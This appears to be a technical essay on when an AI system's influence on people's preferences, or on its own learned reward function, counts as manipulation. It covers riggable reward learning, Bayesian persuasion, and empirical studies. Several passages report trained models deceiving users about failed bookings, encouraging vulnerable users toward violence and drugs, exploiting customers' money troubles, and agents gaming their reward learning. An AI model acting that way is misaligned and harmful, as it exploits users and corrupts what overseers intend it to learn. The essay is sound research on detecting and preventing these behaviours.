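If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, −100 may understate his objection. Carroll and colleagues reply that he could lower that score until converting him no longer increased the total, but that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and so on without end. Adding the scores of different selves makes sense only if they use a common scale, and the model doesn't guarantee one.

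A second case has the same available actions, effects and scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. A nudge energises her, and energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even for times when she is tired. But many people who side with the original Bob would side with the energised Diana.

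If those people are right about both cases, no formula that uses only the model's actions, probabilities and scores can give the right answer in both. Carroll and colleagues do not insist on those judgments. They consider leaving Diana alone more or less acceptable and nudging her hard to judge, because she may have good reason to want some peace. The two cases also differ in ways the model leaves out. For example, conspiracy theories tend to be false, and exercise tends to be healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could list every such fact or elicit it from people as rewards.

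The causal tests have the same difficulty if we apply them to the person's cognitive state. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory and nudging Diana each change the person in every possible world, so both have an individual effect, an average effect and a distributional effect. A system that maximises real-time reward also gains the same number of points from each change. Any threshold that stops the system from converting Bob will also stop it from getting Diana off the couch.

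### Four objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose for such a system. The table applies four of them to Bob and to Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him, and if he becomes a poet he will dislike the life.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob, starting with his original views | Bob, starting as a conspiracy theorist | Derek |
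|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed under inaction | Do nothing | Show them once, then do nothing | Encourage him |
| Real-time reward with zero influence | The person at each step, with only policies that preserve natural development allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
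| Unanimity | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The initial-reward objective can still give a system a motive to influence Bob, even though changing him does not change how the system scores its actions. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and it will convert him again if he returns to his original views. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more of the same. The objective can also lead a system to change the values it serves. Derek's assistant turns him into a poet because ambitious Derek would approve, and then keeps him one even though he now scores his life at −10 per step.

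Under natural shifts, the system scores each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had at that step without it. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would return to his original views after one step of inaction, so the system shows him conspiracy theories only once, provided it fixes its plan at the start. If it replans at every step, it takes Bob's current state as its new starting point and never stops showing them. Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives in this category when the protected variable follows a simulated default course. Such objectives allow for growth that would have happened anyway, but do not reward the system for helping people grow further. They also fail to protect Derek. He would never become a poet without encouragement, so he would keep his ambition and the system would keep serving it.

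The zero-influence rule still lets the system choose freely among actions that don't affect how the person develops, such as different ways of sorting Bob's files. In the examples, however, every action except inaction changes the person. Real assistants have more options, but few conversations leave a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions exactly as they would otherwise have been.

Carroll and colleagues propose the unanimity rule themselves, as a way to allow influence that is clearly welcome. A policy π passes if

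EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to the reward function of cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy beats for some versions of the person without being worse for any. The rule generalises a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who suggests that a nudge is acceptable if people consider it beneficial both before and after it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had asked only whether people judge themselves better off afterwards, a condition that Bob's conversion meets.

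Unanimity often leaves only inaction because each version of the person has a veto. The original Bob loses 110 points from a single step of conspiracy theories, compared with inaction, and nothing the system does later can make up for it. Tired Diana also vetoes the nudge. A more capable system faces more vetoes, because the rule covers every version of the person that some policy could bring about, even if nobody intends to use that policy. If a tutor could make a pupil hate mathematics, its lessons would also need the approval of the version of the pupil who hates mathematics. *Constructive Alignment* says that this kind of robustness "collapses alignment into triviality" unless we add some standard for judging how preferences change.

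The rule does permit some influence. In another example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor considers indecision the worst outcome while undecided, and would still consider it the worst after becoming a cook or a teacher, so a system may steer Taylor into either career.

A third man, Charlie, wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. By making him anxious about dehydration, a system can raise his target to three, so that he drinks two. Unanimity permits this, because every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one. But Charlie scored his life at −1 when he missed his old target, and now scores it at −5 because he is anxious and still misses his target. Under the rule, each version of Charlie compares only amounts of water, and none judges whether it is good to become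 a more anxious person. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one cognitive state to another.

A compromise would weigh the different selves instead of giving each a veto. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites Pettigrew's view that people whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. Let w be the weight of the original Bob and 1 − w the weight of the conspiracy theorist. Showing conspiracy theories then scores 100 − 200w per step, and doing nothing scores 110w − 100. The system leaves Bob alone if w is above 200/310, or about 0.65. Weights yield a decision in every case, but the choice of weights now determines which influence is acceptable, which a definition of legitimate influence was supposed to determine. Carroll and colleagues add that a system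 that reassesses the weights at each decision may make inconsistent plans.

### Choosing the baseline

Natural shifts, zero influence and unanimity compare a policy with inaction, as do many of the other measures of influence. The two original criteria of Armstrong and colleagues need no such baseline because they compare every available policy with every other.

Tests that compare all pairs of policies assess the learning process, not any particular choice. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's learning process is riggable, but this does not establish whether the child manipulates the process by asking the mother or by asking the father. Such a test would be even less informative if applied to people's opinions. Almost any two ways of treating a user will lead to slightly different opinions, so nearly every assistant would fail, and the test would not identify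 which policy was at fault.

With a baseline, we can judge a single choice, but the judgement depends on which baseline we use. The next table shows this for the same two parents. A choice counts as influence if the child ends up with a different reward function than it would under the baseline.

| Baseline | Result under the baseline | Child asks the mother | Child asks the father | Child asks nobody |
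|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | Banker | No influence | Influence | Influence |
| Ask the father | Doctor | Influence | No influence | Influence |
| Do nothing | Even mixture | Influence | Influence | No influence |

Each choice counts as influence under two of the baselines but not the third. "Do nothing" is not a neutral baseline, because every question counts as influence when compared with it.

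Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual construction allows such questions, but its verdicts still depend on the default policy. The gridworld agent described earlier walked to the mother, heard "banker" and then collected the money. If the default is to ask the mother, Banker is correct, and the agent's behavior is only slightly wasteful, scoring 9.5 out of a possible 9.9. If the default is to ask the father, Doctor is correct, and the agent has pursued the wrong career. It scores −0.5, when it could have scored 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope. If the default is to ask nobody, an even mixture of Banker and Doctor is correct, and the agent's behavior is again slightly wasteful, scoring 4.5 out of a possible 4.9.

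The mathematics gives no reason to favour one parent over the other. A family might have good reasons to trust the mother's advice, but those would be reasons to consider her influence legitimate.

People may disagree about what counts as inaction for a real system. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook followed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The platform polarises its users if the baseline is life without Facebook, but if the baseline is ordinary use, removing Facebook changes their politics. Carroll and colleagues still consider an inaction policy useful for theoretical analysis, but recommend extra caution where one is hard to define.

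### Judging how the change came about

Recent work tries to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's values by looking at how the changes came about and whether people stand by their new values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, includes instructions for labelling cases in which a user's values became distorted. The labeller must find explicit evidence that something the AI system said or did caused the user's regret or change of values. Regretting an action is not enough, and neither is a change of mind that the user credits to a therapist.

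The labeller must also decide whether the user has adopted moral positions that feel foreign to them or has refined their values. Signs of distortion include the user saying they felt talked into a view, or resenting having left a moral judgement to the system. Causation is therefore only one requirement, and the labeller needs a separate standard to tell distortion from development.

That standard depends on people noticing and objecting, so Bob, a contented conspiracy theorist, would not count as a victim. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that real people may not notice either. Measured at three points in time and compared with a control group, the moral judgements of participants who talked to persuasive chatbots changed lastingly. Yet participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and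 the paper concludes that they were largely unaware of the attempted manipulation. If so, relying on complaints would miss much of this influence. But the ratings do not show that the new judgements were worse or that the chatbots argued unfairly, since people may also fail to notice how much they have learned from a good conversation.

*Constructive Alignment* instead proposes constraints on the whole course τ of an interaction. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires

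D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where θ_T is the person's final state, ε is a tolerance, and D_refl measures how strongly the person now wishes that things had gone differently. Another, inner coherence, limits the conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, added up over time.

Neither constraint protects Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he endorses what happened, and a thorough conversion may leave him with no inner conflict. By contrast, someone who comes to doubt the ethics of their own profession may be torn for years, even if the doubt is justified. The paper also calls for people's values to stay grounded in sound beliefs and for limits on how far a system may shift those values. Requiring sound beliefs would help Bob, but someone would have to judge whether the conspiracy theories are true. A limit on the shift is another measure of effect,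 and it cannot distinguish Bob's case from Diana's.

### A safeguard instead of a definition

Defenders of causal tests can reply that a safeguard does not need to define manipulation. A system that has no effect on anyone's political views in any possible world has not manipulated those views. Passing the test is therefore sufficient for safety with respect to political views, though failing it leaves open whether the influence was legitimate. Designers can apply the test to political views and leave other variables, such as the motivation to exercise, unprotected. This choice separates Bob from Diana because it adds a judgement that the model lacked.

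Only the ban on individual effects fully supports this argument, because a system can pass any of the other tests and still change people's views. Even this ban can miss deception. Suppose that a friend would have talked Bob into the conspiracy theory on Friday, but the system deceives him into believing it on Thursday. By the weekend Bob holds the same views he would have held without the system, so comparing his final views shows no effect. Comparing his views day by day would reveal the difference on Thursday, but not if the friend would also have persuaded him that day. A defender could accept this and say that the safeguard protects people from ending up with worse views because of the system, and that a separate rule should forbid deception.

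The reply works best for variables that the system should not change. A news recommender can do its job without changing anyone's views, but a tutor or therapy chatbot that never affected its users' values would often be useless. A learning agent's correct reward function seems like a clear example of something to protect from the agent's influence, since designers do not want the agent to decide what it should value, but that function may depend on what people value. Suppose designers define it as what the user would have valued if the agent had been off. The agent then introduces the user to poetry, and the user comes to love it, for good reasons and with no regrets. The agent will still treat poetry as worthless to the user, because the user would never have cared for it without the agent.

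## Can influence that averages to zero corrupt the learned values?

An unriggable learning process can still leave the agent with the wrong reward function, even if designers have settled which one is correct and agree on which changes would be illegitimate. In each of the next three examples, the agent's choices have no average effect on what it learns, whatever the history so far.

### Losing at chess on purpose

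Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide both its side and its reward function. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

| Coin | Agent's side | Reward function without the swap | Reward function with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | White | 1 point if white wins | 1 point if white does not win |
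| Tails | Black | 1 point if white does not win | 1 point if white wins |

Each reward function has probability 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning. If the players are equally strong and never draw, an agent that leaves the reward functions alone expects half a point. An agent that swaps them and loses on purpose expects almost a full point, although it scores almost nothing under the reward function that the coin would have selected without the swap.

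Comparing whole distributions does not help, because the swap also leaves the distribution of reward functions unchanged. The earlier example of an assistant that converts each half of its users to the other side's views has the same structure. The swap still has an individual effect in both possible worlds, since the agent always learns the opposite of what it would have learned. The swap also creates an instrumental control incentive, because the agent's expected score would fall if we gave it the reward function it would have had without the swap.

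The process counts as unriggable only if the agent must act before the toss. If it could still swap the reward functions after seeing the coin, it would be choosing between two known goals, and the average would depend on its choice. The agent loses nothing by acting early here, because it benefits from the swap whichever way the coin lands.

### Asking the nearer parent

In the gridworld with the two parents, the father stands one square from the agent's starting point and the mother two. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the agent learns to ask the father and follow his advice. The trip takes three turns, and the agent loses 0.3 points for them. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct, so they also score the agent by the career she would have named.

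| World (mother's answer first) | Career the agent pursues | Score by the agent's own reward function | Score by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | Banker | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BD | Doctor | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| DB | Banker | 9.7 | −0.3 |
| DD | Doctor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 5.2 | 2.45 |

The comparison agent, which learns only from the mother, needs five turns and averages 5.0 points. Compared with it, the ordinary agent saves 0.2 points by walking less but loses 2.55 points by the mother's standard. Even an agent that asked nobody and went straight for the money would do better than the ordinary agent, with an average of 4.9 points. It would score 9.9 if the mother favoured banking and −0.1 if she did not.

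This agent has no preference between the careers and takes the shorter route. Whether it does any damage depends on the mother's authority, because if the father's answer were correct, the agent's 5.2 points would be real. The case is clearer if we replace the father with the infant from the earlier example, who answers at random, because the agent will still ask whoever is nearer.

### Tossing a coin instead of waiting

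Another example is Armstrong's agent that can pick its reward function at random instead of waiting for a person to confirm one. In a 2017 version, the agent is a robot that thinks the person is equally likely to choose tidying or cooking as its task. Choosing at random has zero average effect as long as it gives each task the same probability as the person's decision would. The robot may prefer to choose at random because it then knows its goal immediately.

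For example, suppose the robot will work for ten hours, and the person will announce the decision after four. Each hour on the right task earns one point, and each hour on the wrong task earns nothing.

| Plan | Score the robot expects | Expected score by the person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Never settle the question | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for the person's decision | 8 | 8 |
| Toss a coin at the start | 10 | 5 |

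A robot that waits can only guess for the first four hours, which earns 2 points on average, and then earns 6 points in the remaining six hours, for an expected total of 8. A robot that tosses a coin spends all ten hours on whatever the coin selected and expects 10 points. But the coin disagrees with the person half the time, so the robot earns only 5 points on average by the person's standard. Tossing the coin instead of waiting therefore raises the robot's expected score by 2 points but lowers the person's by 3.

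### Why a settled goal is worth more

The robot's motive follows from a general fact about choosing under uncertainty. Let p be the probability that cooking is the right task. If the robot has all ten hours left and cannot learn anything more, it should spend them on the likelier task, which is worth

V(p) = 10 × max(p, 1 − p)

This is 5 points when p is 1/2 and rises to 10 as p approaches 0 or 1. So the robot expects more points the more certain it is, whichever task it is certain about.

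The same reasoning applies to any two reward functions. Take a plan that would score a under the first and b under the second. Its expected score is p × a + (1 − p) × b, which is a straight line when plotted against p. The agent picks the best plan for each p, so V(p) is the height of the highest line at p. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards.

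Now suppose that something moves the agent's belief from p to p₁ with probability q, and to p₂ otherwise, without changing the average, so that q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂ = p. Convexity implies that

q × V(p₁) + (1 − q) × V(p₂) ≥ V(p)

The agent cannot expect to lose from such influence, because it could always keep its old plan. That plan's value is linear in p, so it would still average V(p). The agent gains if one of the new beliefs makes a different plan better. For example, moving the robot's belief from 0.8 to either 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability gains it nothing, because it cooks in both cases and V still averages 8. Moving the belief from 0.5 to either 0.3 or 0.7, again with equal probability, raises the average from 5 to 7. The same argument holds with more than two reward functions, because a plan's expected score is still a weighted sum of its scores under each of them.

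This is why honest evidence is valuable. But the calculation uses only the agent's estimate, whether or not that estimate tracks what the person wants. If the robot learns from the person, its actual expected score rises along with V. If it learns from a coin, the probability that the person wants cooking remains p however the coin lands, so no plan can have a true expected score above V(p). The coin therefore cannot improve the true result, but the robot can use it in place of a source that would have.

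The gridworld agent's gain also comes from settling its goal. With an even mixture of the two reward functions, it could expect at most 4.9 points, compared with 5.2 after asking the father. The agent values the mother's advice as much as the father's, but hers takes longer to get.

In the chess example, the agent gains by pairing each reward function with the side from which it is easier to satisfy. Convexity does not explain this gain, because the agent ends up certain of its reward function with or without the swap. A zero average effect fixes how often each reward function comes up, but not the circumstances in which it does. An agent can therefore gain by influencing those circumstances, even if no choice makes it more certain of its goal.

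### A prosecutor's choice of evidence

Economists have studied what one person can achieve by making another's beliefs vary without changing their average. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests and witnesses to use, and must report the result honestly.

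The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After an incriminating result, the judge's probability of guilt is therefore 30/60 = 0.5, just enough for her to convict. After any other result, it is zero. Her average probability of guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation.

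| Investigation | Average belief in guilt | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth | 0.3 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best | 0.3 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty. She also knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she reasons correctly. Her verdicts are right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

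The investigation has no average effect on the judge's belief but a large average effect on her verdicts, because each verdict depends on whether her belief reaches 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rational updating fixes only the average belief, so some investigation can produce any spread of beliefs whose average equals her prior. A designer who tests only whether an AI system shifts people's average belief could therefore miss a large change in their actions, which a test of those actions would reveal.

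A ban on individual effects on the target would not stop the prosecutor either, since the investigation does not change who is guilty. But an agent that learns its own reward function differs from the prosecutor because it is also the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor does best by revealing everything if his payoff is convex in the judge's belief. The agent's payoff V(p) is convex in its own belief, so, ignoring any reward lost in the process, it gains most by becoming certain about its reward function. If the learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent can become certain only by learning the truth, but if the process is merely unriggable, letting a coin flip decide the reward function may benefit it just as much.

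### A few vulnerable users

An average over people can also hide harm to a few of them. In a therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, 2% of users were open to manipulation. It was one of several experiments that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. The researchers let the model talk to users played by other language models, retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process.

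At first, every user rewarded harmful replies. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage violence and drug use in therapy conversations, and to agree with extreme political opinions. It also told users their travel bookings had gone through when the booking tool had failed. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.

The researchers then let only the vulnerable therapy users reward such replies. These users had traits that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, while the others had independent characters. In one example with two users who differed only in these traits, the same trained model encouraged the vulnerable user and gave the other appropriate advice. The model could target users without an explicit hint of gullibility because it also learned to use other differences between the groups.

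Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target in this way. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit raters' weaknesses only in ways that work on average across all of them. With users, by contrast, the model can pick up information about the person from their messages.

They tried two safeguards. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour in therapy hardly decreased, although the model's scores on safety benchmarks improved. Second, they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They tested several versions of this screening, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations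 as negative examples. Screening often helped, but no version was best in every task. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other research, in which training models to produce true statements can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect. According to the report, most proposed ways of training models not to manipulate have had mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations.

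The therapy result does not refute the average criterion, because an effect of about two percentage points is small but not zero, and a large enough experiment will detect it. If about half of users would experience the outcome anyway, an experiment with 4,800 users in each group has a margin of error of about two points. A designer can deal with small effects by using larger samples and not treating a small average as harmless, but finding effects that cancel exactly requires a different comparison.

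### Later evidence from real systems

*Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, found some evidence that real people, and not only simulated users, reward harmful replies. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. A system trained to predict people's preferences also sometimes ranked the replies with greater potential for distortion higher, although it was intended to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

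About one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, and fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At a rate of one in a thousand, 100 million conversations would still include 100,000 such cases. But these figures do not measure an average effect, because they describe what the conversations might lead to and include no comparison with people who did not use the chatbot.

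*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for the replies of 15 language models that advise customers. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without further instructions, the model always recommended the refund. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

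The researchers paired each message that disclosed a vulnerability with a control message that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then calculated

τ = (e_goal,vulnerable − e_none,vulnerable) − (e_goal,control − e_none,control)

where e is the share of replies that used the customer's situation to push the option that the business wanted to sell. The first bracket is the effect of giving the model a sales goal when the customer is vulnerable, and the second is the same effect when the customer is not. A positive τ means that the goal leads the model to exploit vulnerable customers more than others.

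Across nine openly available models, τ was 6.7 percentage points for emotional distress and 10.4 points for money problems. For customers who said they knew little about the subject, it was −3.4 points, so the models used customers' lack of knowledge less often than they used the knowledge claimed in the control messages. τ also varied by model. For money problems, it was 21.6 points for the newest Gemini model and −6.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging over all vulnerabilities or all models would combine positive and negative effects. Of the 15 models, 12 targeted distress or money problems. No real customers took part, so the experiment covers only what the models wrote.

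Many researchers fear that chatbots flatter their users and so push them further in the direction they already lean. If equal numbers lean each way and the push is equally strong, the average decision stays the same while everyone becomes more extreme. To test for this effect, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants were then randomly assigned to decide alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

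The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot also narrowed the gap, but by less. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 expert researchers, 82.3% of whom predicted a wider gap. They suggest that people learn something from the chatbot's arguments and discount the flattery they expect.

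This is reassuring about one feared pattern. It also shows that an average over everyone can hide helpful influence, because moving both sides towards the middle cancels out just as moving them apart does. But the result is itself an average within each group, so some people may still have become more extreme.

Evidence on political attitudes is more mixed. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised issues, but that explicitly sycophantic or explicitly anti-sycophantic chatbots sometimes shifted those attitudes.

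### Splitting the average

Defenders of the average criterion can reply that cancelling effects usually show up when we look at the right subgroup. Conlon and Schwardmann did this by separating people according to their initial leaning. The same approach works for all three examples at the start of this section.

| Example | Cases to examine | Reward function | Its probability without interference | Its probability with interference |
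|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Coin lands heads | White should win | 1 | 0, if the agent swaps |
| Gridworld | Mother favours banking | Banker | 1, if the agent asks her | 1/2, if it asks the father |
| Robot | Person will choose cooking | Cooking | 1, if the robot waits | 1/2, if it tosses a coin |

In the remaining cases (the coin lands tails, the mother favours medicine, or the person will choose tidying), the probability rises by the same amount, so the total effect is zero. The split depends on a fact the agent does not know when it acts. If the agent knew it, the process would already be riggable, so a better-informed agent has fewer ways to exert influence that averages to zero. Where the agent can tell the groups apart, as in the therapy experiment, the criterion already applies to each group.

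This reply is good, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made the average criterion attractive. Someone has to choose which fact to split the cases by, and in all three examples that fact determines the correct reward function. The designer therefore needs to know what the target is, which the average criterion was supposed to make unnecessary. The comparison also needs a baseline, because banning every effect within the subgroup would prevent the agent from learning the mother's answer.

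Auditors may also fail to think of the relevant subgroup. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation. When the training data covered all four situations in the study, the classifiers ranked an exploitative sales reply above another sales reply 84.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 73.0% for a situation missing from the training data.

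Sometimes there is no record of what the person would have decided. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to choose between cooking and tidying, and starts work before the person has considered the choice. If half of a large group of robots wait for their owners to decide and the other half toss coins, about half of each group will end up cooking. Nobody can divide the coin-tossing robots according to what their owners would have decided. The experimenter could ask the owners beforehand, but the question might itself lead them to form a preference.

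## Do the two criteria ever lead to different behaviour?

The chess player that swaps its goals, the agent that asks the nearer parent and the robot that tosses a coin all satisfy the ban on average effects but violate the stricter ban on individual effects. The stricter ban might still not have stopped them. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any agent with an unriggable learning process behaves exactly like some agent with an uninfluenceable one. Whether the stricter ban changes what an agent does therefore depends on which possible worlds and reward functions the designers allow.

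### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that a learning process ρ is unriggable for a prior ξ. According to Theorem 4, there is another process ρ′, and a prior ξ′ over a possibly larger set of worlds, that meet three conditions:

1. The priors ξ and ξ′ give the same probability to each next observation, whatever the history and the agent's action.
2. After every complete history, ρ and ρ′ have the same expected reward function.
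3. The process ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The first two conditions guarantee the same behaviour. A policy's value is the sum, over all complete histories, of each history's probability times its score under the expected reward function. Neither the probabilities nor the scores change, so every policy keeps its value and the same policies remain optimal.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, so a process with an average effect can't have a match of this kind. The theorem shows that all other processes have one if the set of worlds is large enough. A world specifies what the agent would observe after every sequence of actions, including those the agent never takes, so there are usually far more worlds than histories. With two actions and two observations, three rounds allow 64 complete histories but 16,384 worlds. We can choose a target for each world, as long as the targets average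 to the right reward function over the worlds that fit each history.

The proof gives a recipe for choosing them. Let e(h) be the original estimate after history h. When the agent takes action a and observes o, its estimate changes by

τ(hao) = e(hao) − e(h)

Because the process is unriggable, this change averages to zero over the possible observations, whatever the action. The new target in world u is

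e(h₀) + Σ τ(h)

where h₀ is the empty history and the sum runs over every longer history that some sequence of actions would produce in u. The new prior treats the results of different actions as independent. An agent that has followed one course of action knows the changes along it, but it has no evidence about the changes it would have met elsewhere, so those average to zero. Its expected target is the starting estimate plus the changes it has actually gone through, which is the original estimate.

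### Rewards that no parent proposed

In the example with four equally likely worlds, the child can ask only one parent. Its initial estimate is an even mixture of Banker and Doctor. Hearing "banker" changes this estimate by ½ Banker − ½ Doctor, and hearing "doctor" changes it by the opposite amount. The recipe adds the changes from both parents' answers, although the child will hear only one.

| World (mother's answer first) | New target | Child's score under the target |
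|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 Banker − 1/2 Doctor | 14.5 |
| BD | 1/2 Banker + 1/2 Doctor | 5.5 |
| DB | 1/2 Banker + 1/2 Doctor | 5.5 |
| DD | 3/2 Doctor − 1/2 Banker | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely. Their targets average to (3/4 + 1/4) Banker + (−1/4 + 1/4) Doctor, which is Banker, and the expected score is (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10. If the father says "doctor", the child averages the targets in BD and DD and gets Doctor, with an expected score of 1. The other two answers work the same way, so the child acts as before.

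The earlier argument that this child's original process is influenceable relied on probabilities not exceeding 1. The weights inside a reward function have no such limit, so 3/2 in one world can make up for 1/2 in another. But the resulting target is one that neither parent suggested. In BB, where both parents favour banking, it penalises success in medicine.

The solution is not unique. Armstrong and colleagues also give one in which the target is twice Banker in BB, twice Doctor in DD, and zero for everything when the parents disagree.

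None of this improves the agent's choices for anyone. In the gridworld, the agent still asks the father because he is nearer. If it can hear only one parent per episode, its scores under the new targets are 14.7, 0.2, 4.7 and 1.2 in the four worlds. These average 5.2, as before, and the average measured by the mother's answer is still only 2.45.

Another way to build an uninfluenceable counterpart is to keep Banker and Doctor but change the worlds. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 forum post, describes a ghost with an opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are now only two worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might hold. If each has probability 1/2, the child still hears "banker" half the time from either parent. But the parent the child didn't choose would now always have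 given the same answer, whereas in the original setup the two parents' answers were unrelated.

### The chess player with a fixed target

In the chess example, the agent can swap its two possible reward functions before the coin toss and then earn its point by losing. The reward function W gives 1 point if white wins, and N = 1 − W gives 1 point if white does not win.

Each world specifies how the coin would land without the swap and how it would land with it. In HT, it would land heads without the swap and tails with it. If all four worlds have probability 1/4, each result is consistent with two of them, and the targets must satisfy four equations.

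| Agent's choice | Coin | Worlds that fit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | Heads | HH, HT | ½ R_HH + ½ R_HT = W |
| No swap | Tails | TH, TT | ½ R_TH + ½ R_TT = N |
| Swap | Heads | HH, TH | ½ R_HH + ½ R_TH = N |
| Swap | Tails | HT, TT | ½ R_HT + ½ R_TT = W |

We can pick any function for R_HH. The equations for heads then give R_HT = 2W − R_HH and R_TH = 2N − R_HH. Either equation for tails gives R_TT = R_HH, so the four equations are consistent. The recipe from the proof sets R_HH to ½W + ½N, which is half a point whatever happens. R_HT is then 2W − ½, which is 1.5 points if white wins and −0.5 otherwise.

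The next table assumes that the players are equally strong and never draw, and that an agent that tries to lose always succeeds.

| World | Target | Expected score without the swap, playing to win | Score with the swap, losing on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.5 whatever happens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HT | 1.5 if white wins, otherwise −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| TH | 1.5 if white does not win, otherwise −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
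| TT | 0.5 whatever happens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1 |

The process is now uninfluenceable, because each world has one target and the agent updates its beliefs about the world by the rules of probability. The swap has no individual effect on the target. No causal path leads from the agent's decision to the target, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the target either, but the agent still swaps and loses on purpose.

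### Whether designers can rule out the extra worlds

A defender of the stricter criterion can object that only HH and TT are possible, because the swap affects only the reward functions and the coin would land the same way with or without it. In HH, the target would then have to be W if the agent had not swapped and N if it had. A fixed target cannot be both, so the process has no uninfluenceable counterpart with the same estimates.

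The objection is correct about such a coin, but it depends on a counterfactual fact. The technical note *Counterfactuals on POMDP* explains how to calculate such facts from a model. We use what the agent observed to update our beliefs about the hidden state, then predict where another action would have led from that state. This calculation distinguishes three possible coins, each of which lands heads half the time whatever the agent does.

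| Effect of the swap on the coin | Possible worlds | If the coin landed heads without the swap, chance of heads with it | Fixed targets that match the original estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | HH, TT | 1 | None |
| The two results are unrelated | All four | 1/2 | Functions such as 2W − ½ |
| It always reverses the result | HT, TH | 0 | W in HT, N in TH |

For the coin in the last row, the targets are the two original reward functions. In HT, the swap makes the coin land tails instead of heads. This changes the agent's side, but the agent wants white to win either way. Swapping, which looked like tampering with a reward function, now looks like picking the easier side.

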